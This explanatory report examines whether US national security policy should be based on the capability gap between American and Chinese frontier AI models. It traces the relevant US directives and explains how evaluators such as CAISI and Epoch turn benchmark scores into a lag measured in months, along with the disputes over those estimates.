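# Should the US base national security policy on how its frontier AI compares with China's?

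## What is being compared, and how did the comparison enter US policy?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading general-purpose AI models, software that answers questions, writes computer code and carries out long tasks with little supervision. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. US agencies, AI companies and research institutes regularly estimate how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, usually in months. That figure, the capability gap, is the time since the best US models reached the level that the best Chinese models have now. If a Chinese model released in November can do what a US model could already do in March, the gap is eight months. Officials and executives cite such estimates when they argue about selling chips to China, investment, regulating AI at home, and whether the US could safely slow its AI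 development.

### The companies and the technology

The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI researchers and makes the Claude models; and Google, which makes the Gemini models. Their main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI; and Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing company that makes the Qwen models.

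A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Many Chinese developers release their best models as open-weight models, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the weights. A US government laboratory comparing the two countries' models can therefore test the Chinese open-weight ones on its own machines without asking the developers.

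Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, and it depends mainly on the number and quality of advanced chips. Since October 2022, US export controls have covered advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Transferring these to China either requires a licence or is forbidden. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, testified to a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that the Chinese start-ups were short of compute because of these controls and because they had less access to capital.

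Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer can do this with its own models, or with a competitor's against the competitor's wishes. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling competitors' models against their wishes on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns. All three companies sell models that compete with the Chinese ones. Chan took the accusations seriously but did not think copying explains all of China's progress, since Chinese laboratories also publish research that American researchers recognise as original.

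### Four things called "the gap"

People who speak of the AI gap between the US and China may mean a gap in what their models can do, how much compute they have, how widely people use their models, or what their armed forces do with AI. A lead in one of these areas doesn't guarantee a lead in the others, and China may be ahead in at least one.

The first point of comparison is compute. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. As of Chan's testimony in April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year, roughly nine times as much per company per year as Alibaba. Chan told the committee that if compute were all that mattered, the US would hold the decisive advantage.

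Adoption looks quite different, and neither country leads on every measure of it. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But American companies earn far more revenue from their models.

The more capable model also does not always attract more users. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It outscored gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on seven of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's results. Yet a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss had a month after its own release.

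Military use is even harder to infer from a test score. The armed forces can't benefit from a model until they have bought it, secured it and trained people to use it, and this has been slow in the US. In June 2026 President Trump gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to revise their procurement to close "the capability gap". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) uses this term for the gap between the AI that the American public can use and the AI that US national security staff can use, not for a gap with China.

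Here, "the gap" without a qualifier means the difference in model capability, because that is what the published figures in months measure. Compute is the main input to capability but does not fully determine it. Chan attributed the Chinese laboratories' closeness to the frontier to efficient engineering, smuggled chips, computing power abroad and distillation, among other things. Capability in turn affects adoption and military use, but so do price, openness and procurement rules. A lead of some months in capability may or may not, therefore, produce a lead in either.

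### From worry to official duty

American fears of losing to China in AI go back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in the field by 2030. That same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual work, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an essay highly critical of the race narrative, recounts this story from the New Yorker. The essay discloses that Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also paid for think-tank work that informed the Biden administration's approach. In 2021 the National Security Commission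 on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for more military AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. These early fears and warnings were not based on regular testing of Chinese models against American ones.

The first presidential memorandum on AI and national security dates from 24 October 2024. Lael Brainard, then the president's economic adviser, explained its premise on the day: as Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, put it, keeping US leadership in the most advanced models would be vital to national security. Relative position was thus a security interest before anyone had an official way to measure it. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*,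 known as NSM-25, then asked for several pieces of the measurement:

- Within 180 days Brainard's office was to coordinate an assessment of the competitive advantage of the US private AI sector. Biden suggested that it look at chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power with its electricity, and companies large enough to build frontier models.
- Within 90 days the National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to review intelligence priorities, so that the agencies would better spot foreign threats to the US AI industry.
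- Within 180 days the AI Safety Institute, a new body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was to develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

The intelligence task concerned spying, theft and supply chains more than model quality. The benchmarks were for AI systems in general, and the institute's first job was to test American frontier models before release, with the developers' consent. In the public text, Biden never names China or orders anyone to estimate how far behind it is, though there was also a classified annex. He did define a frontier model by its performance on public benchmarks, the same measure that later estimates of the gap use. The 180-day deadlines fell in April 2025, three months after he left office.

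By then DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had changed the debate by releasing R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. R1 is an open-weight model that reasons through a problem at length before it answers. Experts had earlier put the American lead at three years or more. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), a report for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, treats R1 as the most notable sign that the lead had shrunk to months. It credits better algorithms and a strategy of following fast. R1 was a surprise both because a Chinese start-up had got so close under export controls and because anybody could download the model.

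Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and, according to Transformer, an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI, said R1 proved Trump right because it showed that the race was close and the order had hobbled American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. Given the timing, R1 probably did not influence the decision, but Sacks cited it afterwards as a justification. This was an early case of someone drawing a conclusion about domestic regulation from a Chinese model's performance.

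On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. Its new tasks include leading assessments of the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems, and "the state of international AI competition". CAISI must also look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models. NSM-25 had lacked such an explicit instruction to measure, and the new one lists capability and adoption separately.

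CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking follows that division, with separate parts on test scores, downloads, and the model's agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. That agreement was about 26% when testers asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The report found that the model lagged the leading American models, but it does not give the gap in months.

Lutnick wants CAISI to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation and to guard US companies against burdensome foreign regulation, so the office that compares US and Chinese models is also expected to help the US side. That is a reason to check its methods, but hardly proof of bias. In its Kimi report, CAISI published a mathematics result in which the Chinese model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5, 93.1% to 91.8%.

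Seven weeks later, the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the heading "Winning the Race". Its first sentence, which CNAS reprinted in *Noteworthy* (2025) with comments by its researchers, places the US "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the next sentence, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. An ecosystem is closer to adoption than to model capability, so a country could lead by months on every benchmark and still lose the race as the White House described it. The plan also called for monitoring and testing foreign models. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed its recommendation that agencies monitor foreign frontier AI projects with a possible bearing on national security. CSET, in *Trump's Plan for AI*, highlighted an order for NIST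 to test Chinese frontier models for alignment with Communist Party directives.

Congress added its own requirement through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), became law on 18 December 2025 and told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee, chaired by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must assess, among other things, where adversaries' AI may be heading in technology, operations and doctrine, including any pursuit of AGI. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, with a public version. Because the assessment must cover future developments and the use of AI as well as the technology, a backward-looking count of the gap in months would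 answer only a small part of it. The section lapses at the end of 2027.

Trump's procurement memorandum of 5 June 2026 rescinded and replaced NSM-25, which the White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) described as outdated and a burden on adoption. The new memorandum directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens US security or competitiveness, including chips, models, applications and government policies. It also directs the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies. Its stated aim is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. CAISI's mandate did not come from NSM-25, so the rescission left it in place. On 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models, according to a summary by scholars at Fudan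 University (2026). Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interpreted the two directives together as a turn towards caution.

In early December 2026, Congress had not yet settled whether the NDAA for fiscal 2027 would add further tracking duties. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) received one amendment to create a permanent Pentagon cell that would monitor China's progress towards AGI and advanced military AI, and another to require annual Commerce Department reports on China's AI capabilities and chips. Filing an amendment with the committee only requests a vote, so neither duty is in force. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). By the first days of December, negotiators had cleared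 three bills on chips and chipmaking tools for inclusion and expected to publish the final package within days, Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### Measuring and deciding

NSM-25, Lutnick's statement, section 1535 and the 2026 memorandum all order an assessment of rival AI or of America's own position. None specifies what the government should do if the gap turns out to be three months, twelve months or zero. People who cite the gap have to decide for themselves what policy follows from it, and they reach different conclusions. In July 2026, when new models from Moonshot and Alibaba seemed to some in Washington to have cut the lead to weeks, Chow identified three choices facing policymakers: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get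 the rest of the world to use American AI. A small gap could be a reason to guard American models more closely, since little separates the two sides, or equally a reason not to, since a Chinese equivalent will soon be free to download.

Basing national security policy on the gap raises two questions. The first is whether the US should measure the gap and, if so, who should measure it and how carefully, given that officials will otherwise hear estimates from companies with something to sell. The second is whether a change in the gap, measured in months, is by itself a good reason to tighten a control, loosen a rule or refuse to slow down. It is consistent to support measuring the gap and still oppose letting the measurement decide policy.

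## How do evaluators turn test scores into a lead in months?

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) reported that it was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own test results as showing a gap of only two months, while DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the gap was three to six months. These estimates differ mainly because the evaluators chose different tests, but they also depend on how evaluators combine scores and date models. CAISI published enough about its method for an outsider to follow most of the calculation.

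### From test scores to a date

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) in five domains. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. Neither it nor the set of ARC-AGI-2 reasoning tasks that CAISI used is public. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 hacking challenges. The table shows the percentage scores of V4 Pro and three American models on each benchmark.

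| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (not public) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
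| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| **Overall score, in points** | | **800** | **749** | **999** | **1260** |

A plain average of the percentages would make a poor yardstick. Models from different years have taken different tests, and a test stops separating good models once they all score close to 100%. CAISI therefore uses an approach based on item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from school testing. Given many students' answers to many exam questions, IRT estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is, both at once. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. CAISI chose the simplest version, which has one parameter per task:

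chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, because σ(0) is one half. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(ability − difficulty), so a given difference in ability between two models multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. In May, those results came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that explicit statistical models of this general kind make benchmarking more accurate and reliable. Their paper was published through NIST, CAISI's parent body, so it is not an outside endorsement.

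In the fit, CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. So mathematics, where V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three tests, counts as much as abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro trailed by 17 percentage points. Statistics can't settle whether equal weighting is right. Someone worried mainly about cyberattacks would want hacking to count for more than a fifth of the total.

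CAISI reports the abilities in points, on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, as in chess ratings. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 has odds of 14 to 1 and succeeds about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time.

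The differences in the table look smaller than that. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, well short of 93%. This is partly because the 14-fold ratio applies to a single task, while a benchmark averages results over tasks of very different difficulty. Both models nearly always solve the easiest tasks and nearly always fail the hardest, which shrinks the difference between their average scores.

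To convert points into months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and draws one straight line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model, defines a frontier model as one more able than every earlier model from its own country, and starts the lines with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason before answering. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how many months earlier the American line was at the level of the Chinese one.

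In May the lines were roughly eight months apart. Matching V4 Pro to a single American model gives nearly the same gap. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier, on 7 August 2025. The two methods won't always agree this closely.

If GPT-5 also scored around 800, American models gained about 460 points between August and the release of GPT-5.5 in April, or about 54 points a month. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points either way, which is about two weeks of progress at that rate. The eight-month estimate could be off by much more than two weeks, but an error that large is more likely to come from the choice of tests, the way CAISI ran them or the dates than from chance.

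### Epoch's index and a leader who speeds up

The research institute Epoch AI publishes a similar score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula with one more parameter:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

CAISI's version works on single tasks and treats all of them as equally good at telling models apart. Epoch works with whole benchmarks and estimates a slope for each. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally difficult on Epoch's scale, at 145.4 points, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. When a model improves from 140 to 150 points, its score should rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

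The scale needs two fixed points because adding a constant to every capability and difficulty, or stretching them all, would fit the scores equally well. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It uses only benchmark scores, without release dates, computing power or country of origin, so the index's steady rise over time comes from the scores themselves.

The index is less precise than its decimals suggest. Epoch AI scored Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at 145.05, with a 90% interval from 142.80 to 146.99. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year, that interval spans more than three months of progress. The gap between two models can also change between editions of the index. In one analysis, Epoch AI put OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 around 7 points apart, but in the table with the Kimi score they are about 3 points apart.

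Both methods reduce a model to one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) concede in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, that a single number can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and defend it as the simplest thing to try. Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models, paid for the work and employs two of the authors. In the paper, the formula predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data. The exceptions followed company lines, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. If American companies specialise in this way, Chinese ones may too, and then the lag in months would depend on which skills a test suite covers.

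A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose the best Chinese model is 8.75 ECI points below the best American one, and the American frontier has been rising by 15 points a year. American models then passed the Chinese model's score 8.75/15 of a year ago, or seven months. If the American frontier had been rising by 20 points a year, the same 8.75 points would be a lag of 5.25 months. The lag would be a quarter shorter, even though the Chinese model would be no better and no closer to the American one in points. Conversely, if the lag stayed at seven months while American progress sped up from 15 to 20 points a year, the gap in ability would widen from 8.75 points to 11.7.

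These speeds are realistic. In the Substack article *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimated that OpenAI's models were gaining 14.3 ECI points a year and Anthropic's 25, or 18.1 without Mythos Preview, which had only a limited release. Points also don't convert to months at a fixed rate. When Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the best closed ones in 2026, the average gap was 8 points and the average lag was four months, which would correspond to 24 points a year.

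### What "a gap of 3 percent" means

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, and the most widely repeated one comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The institute used ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. Stanford HAI gave the difference as both 39 points and 2.7%, and concluded that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". Fortune (2026) repeated the percentage.

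Expressing the 39-point lead as about 2.7% of 1,464 is meaningless because the rating scale's zero is arbitrary. Ratings of this type predict votes from the difference between two models' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would therefore leave all the predictions the same but reduce the lead to 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%. Similarly, 20°C isn't "twice as hot" as 10°C because zero on the Celsius scale is also arbitrary.

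On the usual scale, the 39-point lead on Arena means odds of 1.25 to 1 (10^(39/400)), so the American model should win about 56% of direct comparisons. That is a small lead, and Stanford HAI was right to call the race on Arena close. When DeepSeek's R1 trailed by 5 points in February 2025, voters should have been split almost evenly. But Arena measures which answer people prefer, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site. Although CAISI's scale also has 400 points for a tenfold change in odds, its points are not equivalent to Arena's because they measure success at tasks rather than voters' preferences.

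The Next Web (2026) added to the problem by comparing the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences between benchmark scores and the newer one is a fraction of an Arena rating, so the drop from one to the other doesn't show how much the gap narrowed.

In October 2026 a new "3%" came from an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported that the analyst had compared scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, where DeepSeek's latest model had 81.1 and Anthropic's best had 83.4. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, led with the same percentage. LiveBench scores run from 0 to 100, so a percentage is legitimate here, but this one makes the trailing model look closer than a count of marks lost does. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9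 marks and Anthropic's lost 16.6, a difference of about 14%. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 81.1.

### The dispute over V4 Pro

CAISI's figure of a two-month lag comes from the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report. On those, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months before. DeepSeek itself claimed a longer lag. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's paper as saying that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) thought this broadly consistent with estimates that the US leads by seven months. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found in *DeepSeek V4* that the model "feels further" behind than DeepSeek admits. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore actually disagree over whether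 the lag is six months at most or about eight.

On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scores 199 points below Claude Opus 4.6, and closing that gap would roughly triple its odds of success on every task. Most of the gap comes from three benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro trailed by at least 14 percentage points. DeepSeek's report included none of these three. On the other six benchmarks in CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro was either ahead of Opus 4.6 or within five percentage points of it.

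Developers prefer benchmarks that make their model look good. CAISI states that it committed to its suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. This is a good answer to the charge that it chose tests that a Chinese model would fail, but it doesn't show that the suite is the right one. CAISI has since changed the suite. Its July report no longer includes abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weak spots, and estimates that the Chinese model it assessed is about six months behind. Some of the apparent narrowing of the gap since May could come from the change of tests.

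Ready-made indexes also give different lags. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index by the company Artificial Analysis and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems.

CAISI's use of private benchmarks creates another problem because outsiders can't check the questions for errors or bias. Errors are common on public benchmarks, where the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42% across nine benchmarks in one review cited by Stanford HAI. Keeping questions private does mostly prevent contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data and a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

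Some evidence suggests that the choice of tests matters a great deal. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. V4 Pro seems to fit the pattern. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 points on PortBench, the private software engineering test.

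These scores are not enough to conclude that DeepSeek trained on the public questions. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has nearly the same pair of scores as V4 Pro, 73% and 41% against 74% and 44%, so PortBench may just be better at separating the strongest models from the rest. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Of the two private sets, PortBench belongs to CAISI, but the ARC-AGI-2 tasks were made by an outside organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation. Even without PortBench, V4 Pro is well behind on hacking and abstract reasoning.

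Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) give a similar result, though they cover only cyber skills. AISI dates an open-weight model by finding the earlier closed models that perform most like it. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that AISI placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Opus. That placement corresponds to a lag of five to eight and a half months. CAISI's figure is at the upper end of that range, and DeepSeek's "3 to 6" overlaps with the lower end.

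A model's score also depends on how the evaluator runs it. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and developers know their own models best. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings, let V4 Pro reason for as long as those settings allowed, and first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out mistakes. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so matching that score is weak evidence that CAISI's standard agent software, which lets a model use tools over many steps, suited V4 Pro on the long tasks where it fell behind.

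The July assessment shows how large such effects can be. A model from the Chinese developer Z.ai scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommended, so CAISI used the prompt. On a test where models score above 90%, a change of that size can more than triple the odds of a correct answer, as a rise from 90% to 97% does.

On the long tasks, CAISI also gave every model the same limit on how much text it could read and write, for instance one million weighted tokens on PortBench. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process, and the weighting counts each output token in full and input tokens for much less. An equal token limit is fair in one sense, but a model that reasons at greater length reaches it sooner. Equal spending would be just as defensible, and it might favour V4 Pro, which cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared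 them. Results per dollar matter to a company or a hacker with a fixed sum to spend. An agency that wants to know the most a model can do should raise the limit until the scores stop rising.

Elicitation can favour the American side as well. In July CAISI tested the capabilities of some American models with their developers' system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't pull down the scores. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but ordinary customers can't use those versions.

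### Release dates and unreleased models

These lags all count from the day a model became available outside its company, which may be well after it was finished. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch on 7 April, though scaling01 notes that this may not have been the same version. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the lag between release dates understates the American lead. The correction is simple in principle:

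lag between finished models = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

If American companies wait six weeks to release their models and Chinese companies don't wait at all, CAISI's estimate of an eight-month American lead would become nine and a half months. If Chinese companies wait just as long, the estimate stays at eight. The Chinese delay is harder to know, because a lab in Beijing could be using a much stronger model internally, and no test of public models would reveal it.

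ChinaTalk reports that Chinese labs have recently been moving away from open weights, which could make their models harder to test. CAISI could not run a closed Chinese model on its own servers. It would presumably have to send its private questions to the developer's computers, and the questions might not stay private for long.

CAISI's figure measures how long ago American models were at V4 Pro's present level. That was in August 2025, and the date would be the same however strong an unreleased model OpenAI had in its laboratory. People often object that the US must be further ahead than CAISI found because American companies are holding back their newest models, but this confuses CAISI's backward-looking gap with the gap between the two countries' best models today. CAISI's figure depends instead on how long OpenAI held back GPT-5.

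Unreleased models do matter for the forward-looking gap, a forecast of how long the trailing side will need to reach the leader's current best. If each country improves at a constant speed, the backward-looking gap is the difference in points divided by the American speed, and the forward-looking gap is the same difference divided by the Chinese speed. The two gaps are equal only if both countries improve equally fast. When the American side accelerates, the backward-looking gap can stay the same or shrink while the time China needs to catch up keeps growing.

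scaling01 worked out both for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The trend lines gave a backward-looking gap of 6.1 months. The Chinese line would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Both scores were the writer's own estimates, since Epoch had not yet published one for either model. The forecast also assumes that Chinese progress continues at its past rate, although that rate depends on access to chips, on talent and on how much Chinese labs can learn from American models. An official choosing between the two figures has to trade relevance for certainty: the forward-looking gap is closer to what most policies are about, but nobody can check it until the Chinese model arrives.

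## How far behind US models are Chinese models, and at what?

Most estimates since 2025 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones in general capability. The ECI has tracked this gap the longest. In data running to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

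To measure the gap on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap therefore grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came out in September 2025 with a score a little below that of OpenAI's o3, which was then five months old. By mid-December no Chinese model had passed o3, so the gap had grown to eight months. An estimate made just after a big Chinese release will therefore show a smaller gap than one made just before.

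### Government tests up to July 2026

In CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of Kimi K2 Thinking that November, the Chinese models trailed US models most in hacking. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40% of the hacking exercises in Cybench, and GPT-5 solved 74%. On MMLU-Pro, an exam of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking also solved 40% of Cybench and did better than V3.1 on a second hacking test, but CAISI called it only a modest improvement.

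CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind US models. Z.ai released the next model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Overall, it was about six months behind, performing like GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking, it was just over four months behind, performing like Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On PortBench, CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it between the later Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding.

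In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trailed closed American models by four to seven months at hacking. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI tested the models on 70 narrow tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from first entry to final goal. The tasks range from some that a data analyst might manage to some that require ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On the main range, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also thinks it slightly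 underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

The difference between a four-month lag and a seven-month lag is about one model release. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 about ten weeks apart, so a Chinese model that matches Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.5 moves from one end of AISI's range to the other. An evaluator who dates Chinese models by their nearest American equivalent can't measure the lag much more precisely than the time between American releases.

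Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an executive at the company AiEnsured, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* that the lag had fallen from ten months to four and would soon vanish, but he was comparing the top of the 2025 range with the bottom of the 2026 range. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the latest American jump in hacking ability, which came in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

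### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, eight days after the date on CAISI's GLM-5.2 report. Moonshot says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would make it one of the largest open-weight models ever. The company published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks itself, yet K3 failed to beat Fable 5, the strongest American model, on about two-thirds of them.

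K3 did better in outside rankings. Voters on Arena preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, which is building the part of a website that visitors see. It tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking, and the company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world on its index. On the first day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that the model had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said American executives and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, and suggested that this lead might have collapsed. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called K3 a genuinely capable model.

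A week after the launch, the British and American institutes published a joint test of K3's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its main benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like on the target. The most cyber-capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The benchmark score also counts partial progress. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2% for K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models.

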